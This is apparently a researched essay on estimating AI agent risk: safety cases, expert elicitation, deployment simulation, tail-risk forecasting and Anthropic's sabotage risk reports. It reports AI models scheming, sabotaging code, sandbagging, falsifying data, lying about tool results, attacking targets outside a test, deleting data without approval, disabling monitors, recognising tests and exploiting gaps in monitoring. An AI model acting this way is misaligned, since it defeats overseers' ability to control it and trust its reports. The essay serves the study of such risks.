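Scheming here means intentionally and covertly pursuing an aim that conflicts with RobotCorp's intentions. The 1 in 40,000 figure is a limit RobotCorp would have to meet, not evidence of how likely the agent is to scheme. The equal split isn't based on evidence either. If mistakes turned out to be harder to prevent, RobotCorp could allow 1 in 25,000 for mistakes and 1 in 100,000 for scheming without changing the total.

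Some of the most important lower-level numbers are missing. Barrett and colleagues haven't divided the scheming allowance between the robots' code and harm the agent could do directly, such as by diverting money through the finance system. Their limit for the code alone is 1 in 40,000, which is already the whole allowance. If direct harm added even 1 in 100,000, the total for scheming could reach about 1 in 29,000, which exceeds the allowance.

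They also don't give a value for *E*, the share of deliberately harmful code changes that RobotCorp's checks must catch before the code enters the product. In an invented example, the agent makes one serious attempt at sabotage in the three months, and the robots' physical safeguards fail to contain 1 in 10 of the defects that reach them. The checks can then miss at most 1 attempt in 4,000, so *E* is 99.975%. By the rule of three, RobotCorp would need to plant about 12,000 harmful changes and catch every one to support that figure. If the agent made ten attempts, RobotCorp would need to plant about 120,000.

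The calculation again assumes that the safeguards fail independently. Barrett and colleagues list shared blind spots among the checking tools as an open objection to their own case, and propose to measure whether the tools miss the same things. They also note that an agent that helped write the tools could give them all the same blind spot, so they would count a tool towards the required diversity only if the agent had no part in building it.

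Barrett and colleagues changed the decision from whether to deploy RobotCorp's agent to whether to keep paying for the missing controls and evidence, and they don't claim that the agent is safe to deploy. An unfinished safety case suits that decision because it identifies the measurements that RobotCorp would have to pay for. The "less than 1 in 10,000" at the top of the case is a target, but a principal who saw only that figure could easily mistake it for a result.

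### Filling gaps with expert judgement

Where nobody can measure a step, analysts often ask experts. The non-profit SaferAI has done this for cyberattacks by people using AI, a different kind of harm from a delegate's own errors but one that calls for the same method. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models, each for one type of attacker, target and attack. The expected damage in a year is the product of four factors:

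attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The analysis breaks the probability that an attack succeeds into the attack's stages, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. It first estimates every factor without AI, from threat reports, past cases and expert review, then estimates how AI changes each one. Because the factors are multiplied together, small changes can compound quickly. If AI raised all four factors by 20%, expected damage would roughly double.

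Because no dataset shows how much an AI model helps a criminal at each stage, Murray and colleagues asked experts to estimate this from scores on two tests of hacking skill, Cybench and BountyBench. A typical question was how likely a given attacker would be to complete one stage with a model that could solve test tasks up to a certain difficulty. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the procedure, in which experts make estimates, discuss them and estimate again. Each expert gives a best guess and a range by answering a sequence of four questions designed to reduce overconfidence.

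In an earlier exercise, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), experts estimated that a criminal group trying to develop and deploy malware had a 25% chance of success without a language model, and that the models of the time might add 5–10%. That would raise the chance to 30–35% if they meant percentage points, but to at most 27.5% if they meant a relative increase. The exercise predates the far more capable models of 2026, so it is now mainly useful as an example of the method.

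Murray and colleagues questioned nine human experts about one of their nine scenarios, which took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. They also disagreed more as the test tasks became harder. For the other scenarios, the researchers used language models that played the part of experts, and a human expert looked for implausible answers. In the scenario that both groups assessed, the language models gave similar probabilities but lower quantities, and they expressed less uncertainty. Without outcomes to compare, their agreement on probabilities doesn't show that either group was right. (A later section examines the accuracy of expert panels.)

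To combine the answers, the researchers ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a value for each factor from the expert's range, multiplies the values and repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible totals. The spread matters even for the invoice agent, because the principal's expected cost depends on the average, which multiplying best guesses can understate. If each of the agent's three probabilities had a 90% chance of lying within a factor of three of the best guess, the average loss rate would be about 1 in 10,000, twice the 1 in 20,000 that the best guesses give. This assumes that the errors are independent and that tripling a figure is as likely as dividing it by three.

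In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage was higher with the AI models of late 2025 than without AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but hope that publishing them will let experts pinpoint their disagreements.

One critic doubted that the detailed questions helped. He suggested describing a new AI model to the experts and asking them directly how much damage it would do in a year. He argued that experts who agree on every step but disagree on the total must disagree about how the steps fit together, and that using a structure chosen by the organisers hides that disagreement. He also thought SaferAI's structure left out important reactions, such as very profitable attacks attracting more attackers and heavy losses leading defenders to spend more on security.

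The first of those reactions can produce a large error. Suppose half of all years bring 10 successful attacks costing $1 million each, and the other half bring 100 attacks costing $10 million each. Across years, the number of attacks averages 55 and the cost per attack averages $5.5 million, so multiplying the averages gives about $303 million a year. The true average is $505 million, because the years with more attacks also have costlier ones.

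SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people asked for a single total may each imagine a different scenario. They cited a textbook's summary of studies from 1988 to 1996, which favoured breaking an estimate into parts. They also wanted to know which steps contribute most to the risk, which a single total can't show. But they conceded that their models assume that factors are independent and defences don't change, and that they hadn't tested whether detailed questions or a direct question gave better estimates of cyber damage. They would like to ask both and use the direct answers to find unrealistic parts of the model.

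The critic's argument is strong for national cyber damage, where attackers and defenders respond to each other and experts must guess most of the inputs. It is weaker for misread invoices, because the principal can measure each step, and an expert asked to estimate the loss rate directly would have little evidence without those measurements.

### Missing branches

People who look at a tree of possible causes tend to overlook what it leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested this in *Fault Trees* with a tree of reasons why a car might not start. The full version had six named branches, such as a flat battery or a faulty fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". People imagined 100 cases of a car failing to start and divided them among the branches.

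With the full tree, people who weren't mechanics put about 8 of the 100 cases under "all other problems". The researchers then gave another group a tree without the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism, which had together received 39 cases from the first group. The second group should have added those cases to "all other problems", for a total of about 47, but they put only 14 there. Most of the missing cases went to the branches they could still see, and the battery's share rose from 26 to 43. Experienced mechanics did better, but they too made only about half the adjustment they should have.

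In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for this shortfall: people might not think of the missing causes, might be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or might trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. If trust is part of the problem, a polished diagram could make a reviewer less likely to notice a gap.

Omitting a branch has worse consequences for an analyst of AI agents. In the experiment, the car had already failed to start, so the cases had to add up to 100, and participants assigned those from a missing branch to other branches. An agent's probability of harm has no fixed total, so if the analyst forgets a branch, the estimate leaves out its probability.

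Barrett and colleagues found gaps of this kind when they compared the RobotCorp case with British government guidance on insider threats, meaning employees who harm their own organisation. They had not considered that an agent might influence employees to do harm, or help an outsider gain access to company systems. They had left misuse by people to a separate safety case, and acknowledged that in a real project this might be a sign that the team had chosen the wrong risks to study.

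When errors are frequent, a principal can estimate how much the tree leaves out. If 3 of the first 20 wrong payments happened in ways the tree didn't list, the listed paths cover about 85% of the errors, and the analyst should divide the paths' total probability by 0.85. The correction is rough with so few errors, and it doesn't help with rare harms, since a path to severe harm may cause none of the first 20.

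### Long chains and vivid scenarios

A long chain of steps can make almost any harm look improbable. An analyst who divides a fraud into six steps and gives each a 50% chance gets a 1.6% chance of the whole fraud. If the true chance of each step, given the ones before it, is 80%, the correct figure is 26%. None of the six guesses looks unreasonable, but together they make the estimate about 17 times too low.

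People are especially likely to underestimate the probabilities of later steps if they judge each step in isolation. A fraudster who has got a false invoice past the agent is probably skilled, so they are more likely than an average fraudster to get past the check too. The chain may also describe only one route. If the fraudster can try a different supplier's name after each failure, multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the chance that a single attempt succeeds, which can be far lower than the chance that the fraudster eventually succeeds.

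Vivid scenarios, by contrast, raise estimates. When American college students and members of the League of Women Voters judged how often people die from 41 causes, they tended to overestimate deaths from dramatic causes such as homicide. An analyst who has just read about an agent emptying a company's bank account may likewise overestimate that risk and neglect the risk of duplicated invoices. Detail can also make a story more convincing, even though no added detail can make it more probable. For example, an agent is at least as likely to pay a fake invoice as it is to pay a fake invoice from a supposed shipping firm on a Friday afternoon, because the first event includes the second.

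The way an analyst divides the tree also affects the estimate. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people gave a cause more weight when it appeared as two branches instead of one. A team that lists five kinds of sabotage and one kind of clerical error may therefore overestimate the risk of sabotage, even if each figure seems modest. To check for this, the team can have some people estimate the overall risk of sabotage and others estimate the risk of each kind, then compare the overall estimate with the sum of the separate ones.

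Wisakanto and colleagues give assessors example scenarios at each level of severity, up to AI systems that use novel weapons or disempower humanity. The examples are meant to prompt ideas and help assessors use the scale consistently, but Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that assessors may anchor on them and overlook less familiar risks. A team could therefore overestimate the hazards in the examples and miss others entirely. These errors partly offset each other in the total, but they would still mislead a principal about which control to pay for.

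## Do tests before release predict misbehaviour after release?

Tests can predict fairly well how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use if the test cases resemble that use and the misbehaviour is common enough to show up in them. The main evidence is a 2026 study in which OpenAI checked two kinds of forecast against what a new model did after release. One kind came from direct testing, and the other was a base rate, the previous model's rate of the same misbehaviour.

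### From benchmark scores to rates in use

Most safety tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a rule for marking the answers. A model that fails 5% of a benchmark will usually misbehave in far fewer than 5% of conversations, because the people who write benchmarks pick prompts that are likely to cause trouble. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or solely on the proportion of passes and failures. They suggest weighting each failure rate by how common that kind of request is:

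estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries

They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, and take the shares from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024.

| Kind of request | Benchmark failures | Share of real queries | Estimated failures per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate | 4.9% | 0.14% | 7 |
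| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 901 |

The last column was calculated by applying the formula to the paper's data. The paper gives about 1,150 for violence and 120 for sexual content, but these figures don't follow from the formula and would reverse the order of the two categories. The benchmark failure rates differ about ninefold, while the estimated frequencies differ about 800-fold.

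The same weighting could change a principal's priorities. Suppose an invoice agent pays 10% of the fake invoices in a test and misreads 0.5% of the blurred scans. If 1 real invoice in 10,000 is fake and 1 in 50 is a blurred scan, the agent will pay a fake once in 100,000 invoices and misread a scan once in 10,000. Fraud may still cost more in total, since the formula leaves out the severity of each error. The formula also assumes that the test's fakes are as convincing as real ones, and a test writer may well have made them harder to spot.

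### Replaying real conversations

Deployment simulation needs no separate weights, because its test cases come from real use in the proportions in which they occur. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does it. The team starts with a random sample of recent conversations between users and the current model, with identifying details removed. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages and has the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit then searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet catalogued. For each known kind, a grader model labels every reply, and the share it flags is the forecast. After release, the team runs the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compares the two rates.

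Using the same graders makes the comparison fair, but an accurate forecast then doesn't show that the graders are right. If a grader misses half of all lies, the forecast and the measured rate will both be half the true rate.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned unsafe content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the others concerned honesty, such as misstating what a tool had returned. The sample left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the results may not apply to an agent that pays invoices.

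Williams and colleagues made the forecasts for the earlier releases retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April. The model was already in use by then, but no one on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compared forecast and actual rates for 60 pairs of a misbehaviour and a release. The two rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rate, and the median error was 1.5-fold. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a 1.5-fold error would mean a forecast of 15 or about 7 in 100,000.

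OpenAI already used a set of tests called Challenging Prompts in its launch decisions. The set consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared it with simulation on unsafe content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

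Three of the six misses by the older test, Challenging Prompts, concerned extremism. Every model had a failure rate of 0% there, so the test couldn't register any change, which explains part of the gap. Without those three cases, simulation would be right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. Only 4 of the 13 cases come from the blind forecasts for GPT-5.4. Simulation got all 4 of these right, and Challenging Prompts got 2.

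Challenging Prompts are also a poor guide to which misbehaviour is most common. GPT-5.4 failed 16.9% of the prompts on violence and 6.7% of those on sexual content, but in real use it produced forbidden sexual content about eight times as often as forbidden violent content. Yu and colleagues' weighting predicts this pattern when one kind of request is much more common than another.

### Comparison with the previous model's rate

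A principal who has records of the last model can forecast the next one's behaviour without testing it, by assuming that nothing will change. This base rate was much harder to beat. Simulation was more accurate for 11 of GPT-5.4's 20 categories, but its average log score was slightly worse, so the results didn't support the study's main hypothesis that simulation would do better overall. These are some of the rates, per 100,000 replies.

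| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, simulated | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Confirmation hacking (asking needless questions instead of doing the task) | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

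Simulation's correlation of 0.91 looks less impressive when compared with the results of using the old rates as the forecast. Some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every release, so any forecast that gets their order roughly right will correlate well with the outcome. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for the old rates. The median error was about 1.5-fold for both. Simulation was wrong by more than a factor of two in five categories, compared with seven for the old rates, but its worst error was larger, at 21-fold compared with about fivefold.

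The average score depends heavily on a few common misbehaviours. The registered analysis mistakenly used 74 per 100,000 as GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, instead of 267.7. Correcting this error changed the method with the better average score from simulation to the base rate, though the difference was not statistically significant in either case. Simulation did worst relative to the base rate on fabricated facts, followed by calculator hacking.

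Simulation predicted the new rate better than the old rate did in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. Williams and colleagues attribute this difference partly to a fixed bias in the simulation, which matters most when the rate changes little. Simulation's better performance on larger changes is an advantage for developers, because they care most about the categories that change.

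But nobody knows before release which categories will change. A principal could use the simulation's forecast only when it predicts a large change, and keep the old rate otherwise. Based on the published rates, which are rounded, the simulation forecast a change of at least 1.5 times in eight categories. Its forecast was closer than the old rate to the actual rate after release in four of them (including lying about tools, where it correctly forecast a threefold rise) and further away in the other four. Eight cases are too few to reject the rule, but they show that 8 out of 11 overstates how much a principal could have gained by using the simulation before release.

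A base rate can't help predict a misbehaviour that has never occurred before. Calculator hacking was new in GPT-5.1, and the automated audit would have found it in simulated conversations before release. In about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, the audit found nothing new. Williams and colleagues calculate that it should have found any new kind of misalignment that occurs at least about 3 times in 100,000 conversations, assuming it detects everything that appears at least ten times in the sample. They support that assumption with one example, a fairly common behaviour.

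### The calculator-hacking error

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but it more than tripled, to 35.2.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. The model and conversations were the same as in real use, so any remaining gap had to come from the simulated environment. They then measured the effect of the change in users' requests by comparing this replay with GPT-5.4's replay of GPT-5.2's conversations. The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors, including this one. Without the error it introduced, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold.

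The team suspects that the main fault was running the model through different software from the live product, and says it has since fixed this. That is encouraging, but the 2.5-fold figure was calculated after the outcomes were known. Errors from the test environment can also cancel out errors from changed requests, so fixing the environment could make some forecasts worse.

The accuracy of the forecasts also depends on which conversations are replayed. Misbehaviour rates often varied more during one model's time in service than they changed between models, though OpenAI also adjusted its systems during those periods. Williams and colleagues conclude that the most recent conversations may be the best ones to replay. They also tried 100,000 WildChat conversations, which outside auditors can use without access to OpenAI's records. With these, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold,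 and the forecasts were right about which of two models was better 64% of the time. A principal's own records should match their future work more closely than either collection. Before giving a new model access to a bank account, a principal could have it process last month's invoices with a dummy payment portal, though a month's invoices would be too few to rule out rare failures.

### Whether models can tell a test from real use

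A test may mislead if the model recognises it as one and behaves differently. In one of three measures of this evaluation awareness, Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from every group of traditional tests as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It also classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. Some of the real conversations resembled tests because users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

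This measures whether a model can spot a test when asked. The other two measures are based on its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that someone was testing its alignment in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of records from traditional alignment tests. Reasoning about graders or oversight more generally, which OpenAI calls metagaming, appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 62% to 76% of the test records. On all three measures, the rate in simulation was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations.

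These results are good evidence that replayed conversations looked realistic to GPT-5.2, but the evidence for newer models is more mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra showed evaluation awareness 9.6% of the time in simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original records. The original records came from several models, so part of the gap may reflect Astra's own tendencies rather than an unrealistic simulation. Rates of metagaming were almost identical in simulation and real use. But OpenAI's system card, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed still more signs of evaluation awareness.

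Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. Astra also voiced awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it did. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. A principal should be similarly cautious about a clean test record if the model often suspected it was being tested.

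The wording of a test's instructions can also affect how often an agent misbehaves. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI couldn't yet tell how much this affected its behaviour.

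### Simulating tools for coding agents

An agent's next step often depends on what a tool returns, which makes a replay harder. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Rebuilding every file, website and database as it stood during the original task is often impractical. According to one reply under *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the forum version of the study, tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that has changed since the model last read it, can make a model suspect that it is being tested. A poor simulation could therefore change both what the agent can do and how it behaves.

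Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to GPT-5.4, with the unreleased GPT-5.5 taking over for the final turn. The simulator could see the original task record, so it could return the same result whenever the new agent made the same call. It also had a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to network services. A judge model then saw a real and a simulated version of the same task and had to pick the real one. The judge chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

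The researchers had tuned the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds, so a different judge might spot clues that this one missed. Comparing simulated rates of misbehaviour with known rates is a better check. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding tasks, its rates were similar to those in the real records, but only just within the margin of error. The forecasts for GPT-5.5 showed more misalignment than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the study doesn't report how GPT-5.5 behaved after release. The evidence that simulation predicts misbehaviour is therefore weaker for agents than for chat.

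OpenAI now regularly includes the method in its safety reporting, and the system cards for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 both give rates from replayed conversations. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks and found serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system, in 34 of them (0.063%). GPT-5.6 Sol had 73 (0.135%) on the same tasks. The difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance, and it remained when OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model had voiced awareness of a test.

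However, the monitor that flagged these cases relied on the models' chains of thought, and Astra's reveal less about misbehaviour than Sol's did. The monitor may therefore have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour, which would explain some of the apparent improvement. Neither model received a flag at the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. Even if the monitor never misses such an action, 54,218 tasks without one are compatible with a rate of up to about 1 in 18,000 tasks.

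### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Replaying conversations can reveal only failures that occur in the sample. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. If people have 100 million conversations with the model, it will occur about ten times. A catastrophic failure could easily be this rare, and the previous model's record probably wouldn't contain it either.

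One way to predict behaviour beyond the test is to measure how close each test case came to failure. A model's replies vary, so a prompt that produces a safe answer once may produce a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a prompt produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. They estimate this probability for each prompt in a small test, then use the highest estimates to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts.

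The method assumes that the extreme values follow a pattern that often appears in the tails of distributions. If *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that only 1 prompt in *n* exceeds, then for large *n*

ln(−ln *Q*(*n*)) ≈ *c* − *k* ln *n*

where *c* and *k* are constants that the researchers fit to the ten highest values in the test. In practice, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent of the probability by the same proportion. In an invented example, the top 1 in 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸, and the top 1 in 1,000 has 10⁻⁶. The exponent has fallen by a quarter. If the pattern holds, it will be −4.5 for the top 1 in 10,000 (a probability of about 1 in 32,000) and about −3.4 for the top 1 in 100,000 (about 1 in 2,400). A test in which no harmful answer ever appeared could thus warn of a prompt that would produce one fairly often.

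Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. When they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of the worst prompt's risk came within a factor of ten of the actual figure. Across all their settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the most extreme ones, was too low 72% of the time. For a developer worried about rare harm, overestimating the risk is usually safer than underestimating it.

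An error of a factor of ten is large for someone pricing a risk, but the forecast may still be accurate enough to decide whether a failure needs attention before release. The forecasts extrapolated to at most about a thousand times as many prompts as were tested, and a deployment may involve far more. Each forecast depends on ten data points, so an unusual test set can make it inaccurate. The method also assumes that future prompts will be of the same kind as the test prompts, and a fraudster can make that untrue by changing tactics. Most experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes less compute to calculate than the chance of any harmful answer but is less relevant.

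If a model rarely gives a harmful answer to a request, it takes many attempts to estimate how often it does so. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had five fairly small open models answer 313 harmful requests 10,000 times each. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, choosing the most likely word at each step. Over 10,000 varied attempts at each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

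Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of attempts needed. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, collect answers from this unsafe version, and weight each harmful one by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer 10% of the time, and the original is 1,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. The original's rate is 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000. In 500 attempts, the unsafe version would produce about 50 harmful answers, while the original would probably produce none. In the experiments, importance sampling used 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary repetition to reach matching estimates.

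The reweighting requires access to the model's internals, which a principal who rents a model usually lacks. It also estimates the risk for only one prompt at a time, and harmless rewording could change a prompt's risk by several orders of magnitude, so testing one version of each invoice many times would be a poor substitute for testing many versions. Angell and colleagues found that they could predict the risk on prompts they hadn't tested by combining their estimates across prompts, using methods like those of Jones and colleagues.

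All of these methods start from particular inputs. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* aims to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour without finding any input that causes it. The method would describe the range of likely inputs mathematically, then calculate how that range changes through each layer of the network, ending with a probability of catastrophe. In the paper's example, an action counts as catastrophic only if 20 internal features are all active at once. If each is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, the probability is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling.

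Assuming that the features are independent is as risky here as it is in a fault tree. If one unusual instruction activated all 20 features, the probability could be as high as 1 in 100. The researchers argue that their estimates needn't be precise to be useful, because a model that would deliberately cause a catastrophe in some circumstances should be far more likely to cause one than a model that could do so only by accident. But their method had not yet outperformed importance sampling in experiments. It also needs a detector that reliably recognises catastrophic actions without ruling out useful models, which they don't yet know how to build.

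## How have AI developers' own risk estimates held up?

A developer that can't measure the probability of a catastrophe can still argue for an estimate, and Anthropic has published such arguments since October 2025. They concern models that its own staff use to write code, generate data and do safety research, so Anthropic is both the developer and a principal. The harm in question is that a model uses its access to tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely.

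| Date | Main models | Pathways to harm | Rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 9 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2" | 8 | Low |

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) presented *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the company's first report of this kind, as practice for obligations it might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for managing catastrophic risks. The report's pathways to harm include a model deliberately underperforming at safety research (sandbagging), planting back doors in code for future models to use, and escaping to run on outside computers.

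No such catastrophe has happened, but that is only weak evidence about whether the ratings were right. The ratings' assumptions are easier to check, and some proved wrong within months.

### Experience with earlier models

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, makes the outside-view part of its argument under the heading "Experience with prior models". The reference class is Anthropic's own earlier models, above all Opus 4.5. Customers had used Opus 4.5 widely, sometimes for high-stakes work, and Anthropic saw none of the warning signs it would have expected if the model had been pursuing a hidden goal. Since Opus 4.6 was similar in training and capability, Anthropic thought it very unlikely to have a dangerous goal of its own.

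Anthropic said this argument works only if the earlier model had similar training, was not dramatically less capable, and showed no significant warning signs despite an active search, and that it can't be used to clear all future models in advance. The argument would also fail for a model that was deliberately avoiding detection and waiting to act, though Anthropic expected that clumsier failures would have given some warning first.

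By April, Anthropic was giving the continuity argument less weight, because Mythos Preview was further ahead of Opus 4.6 than each earlier model had been of its predecessor (*Alignment Risk Update*, 2026). The company also had less confidence in its experiments with deliberately misaligned models, because those had used much weaker models. This is a sensible way to treat a reference class that is going out of date, but Anthropic didn't say how much less weight it gave the continuity argument, so nobody else can tell how far the rating still depended on it.

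### Tests, capability limits and monitoring

The rest of the case is an inside view. Anthropic looked for dangerous goals in Opus 4.6 using simulated scenarios, interpretability research, monitoring of early use and outside testers, and found no evidence of any. It then argued that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such a goal from these tests, partly because the model was poor at complex reasoning that it didn't write down.

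Anthropic also had Opus 4.5 score each training environment from 0 to 100 for how strongly it might encourage a model to seek power. No environment scored above 18, excluding a few where the grader failed to run. The scores are useful for screening but are weaker evidence of safety, because Opus 4.5 was the new model's immediate predecessor and might share its blind spots.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) presented evidence on how likely Mythos Preview was to attempt a harmful action, and how likely an attempt was to succeed despite monitoring and security. Anthropic admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It didn't think these errors posed significant risks with Mythos Preview, but said that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. Three days later, a revised version clarified that a red-team exercise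 had tested only one key component of the training monitor.

By August, much of the case rested on monitoring. Anthropic argued that a model would probably need several attempts to do catastrophic harm, that many of these would be monitored, and that staff would catch at least one and respond. In an invented example, a model makes 20 attempts, and monitoring covers a quarter of them and flags half of those it covers. The chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.875²⁰, or about 93%. With only two attempts, it is 23%. If the model can identify unmonitored work and limit its attempts to that, the chance could be close to zero however many attempts it makes.

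*Anthropic Risk Report*, a long critique by the blogger thezvi, gives some figures on Anthropic's monitoring. One monitor covers a 25% sample of the potentially consequential tool use in the most common coding software. A second stage of filtering cuts false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true alarms. Staff then read about 50 records a week. Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps in monitoring.

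### The August formula

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August covers Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally. Anthropic now divided misalignment into types and estimated the risk from each with the same formula:

risk = P(misalignment occurs) × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of the harm not mitigated

Known misalignment is misalignment that Anthropic has reason to think its models have, such as working around restrictions to finish a task. Unknown misalignment may be pervasive, appearing across a wide range of inputs, or context-dependent, appearing in circumstances so narrow that tests miss it.

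| Type of misalignment | Occurrence | Harm if it occurs | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Already observed | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely | No rating | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Rated together with harm | Low, including the chance of occurrence | Likely |

The total also includes harm from pathways outside the eight on Anthropic's list and from misalignment that someone deliberately engineered. Anthropic considered both risks low.

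The formula is correct by definition, as thezvi pointed out, so its usefulness depends on the inputs. A reader can't multiply a probability of "very unlikely" by a harm with no rating and a "somewhat likely" chance of mitigation. If that harm is the loss of human control over civilisation, the product could be large even if the probability is tiny.

Anthropic wrote that its arguments likely still supported a rating of "very low" for the total risk, but it had rated the risk from engineered misalignment alone as "low". As thezvi noticed, the total must then be at least "low", because it can't be smaller than one of its parts. Perhaps Anthropic was using "low" more loosely for the part than for the total. If it had given numbers, readers could easily have checked whether the total was consistent with its parts.

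### The assumption about covert capabilities

The August report makes eight claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. Most of the other claims are based on taking a lack of evidence of misalignment as evidence that there is none, which is reasonable only if a misaligned model would probably have shown signs of it.

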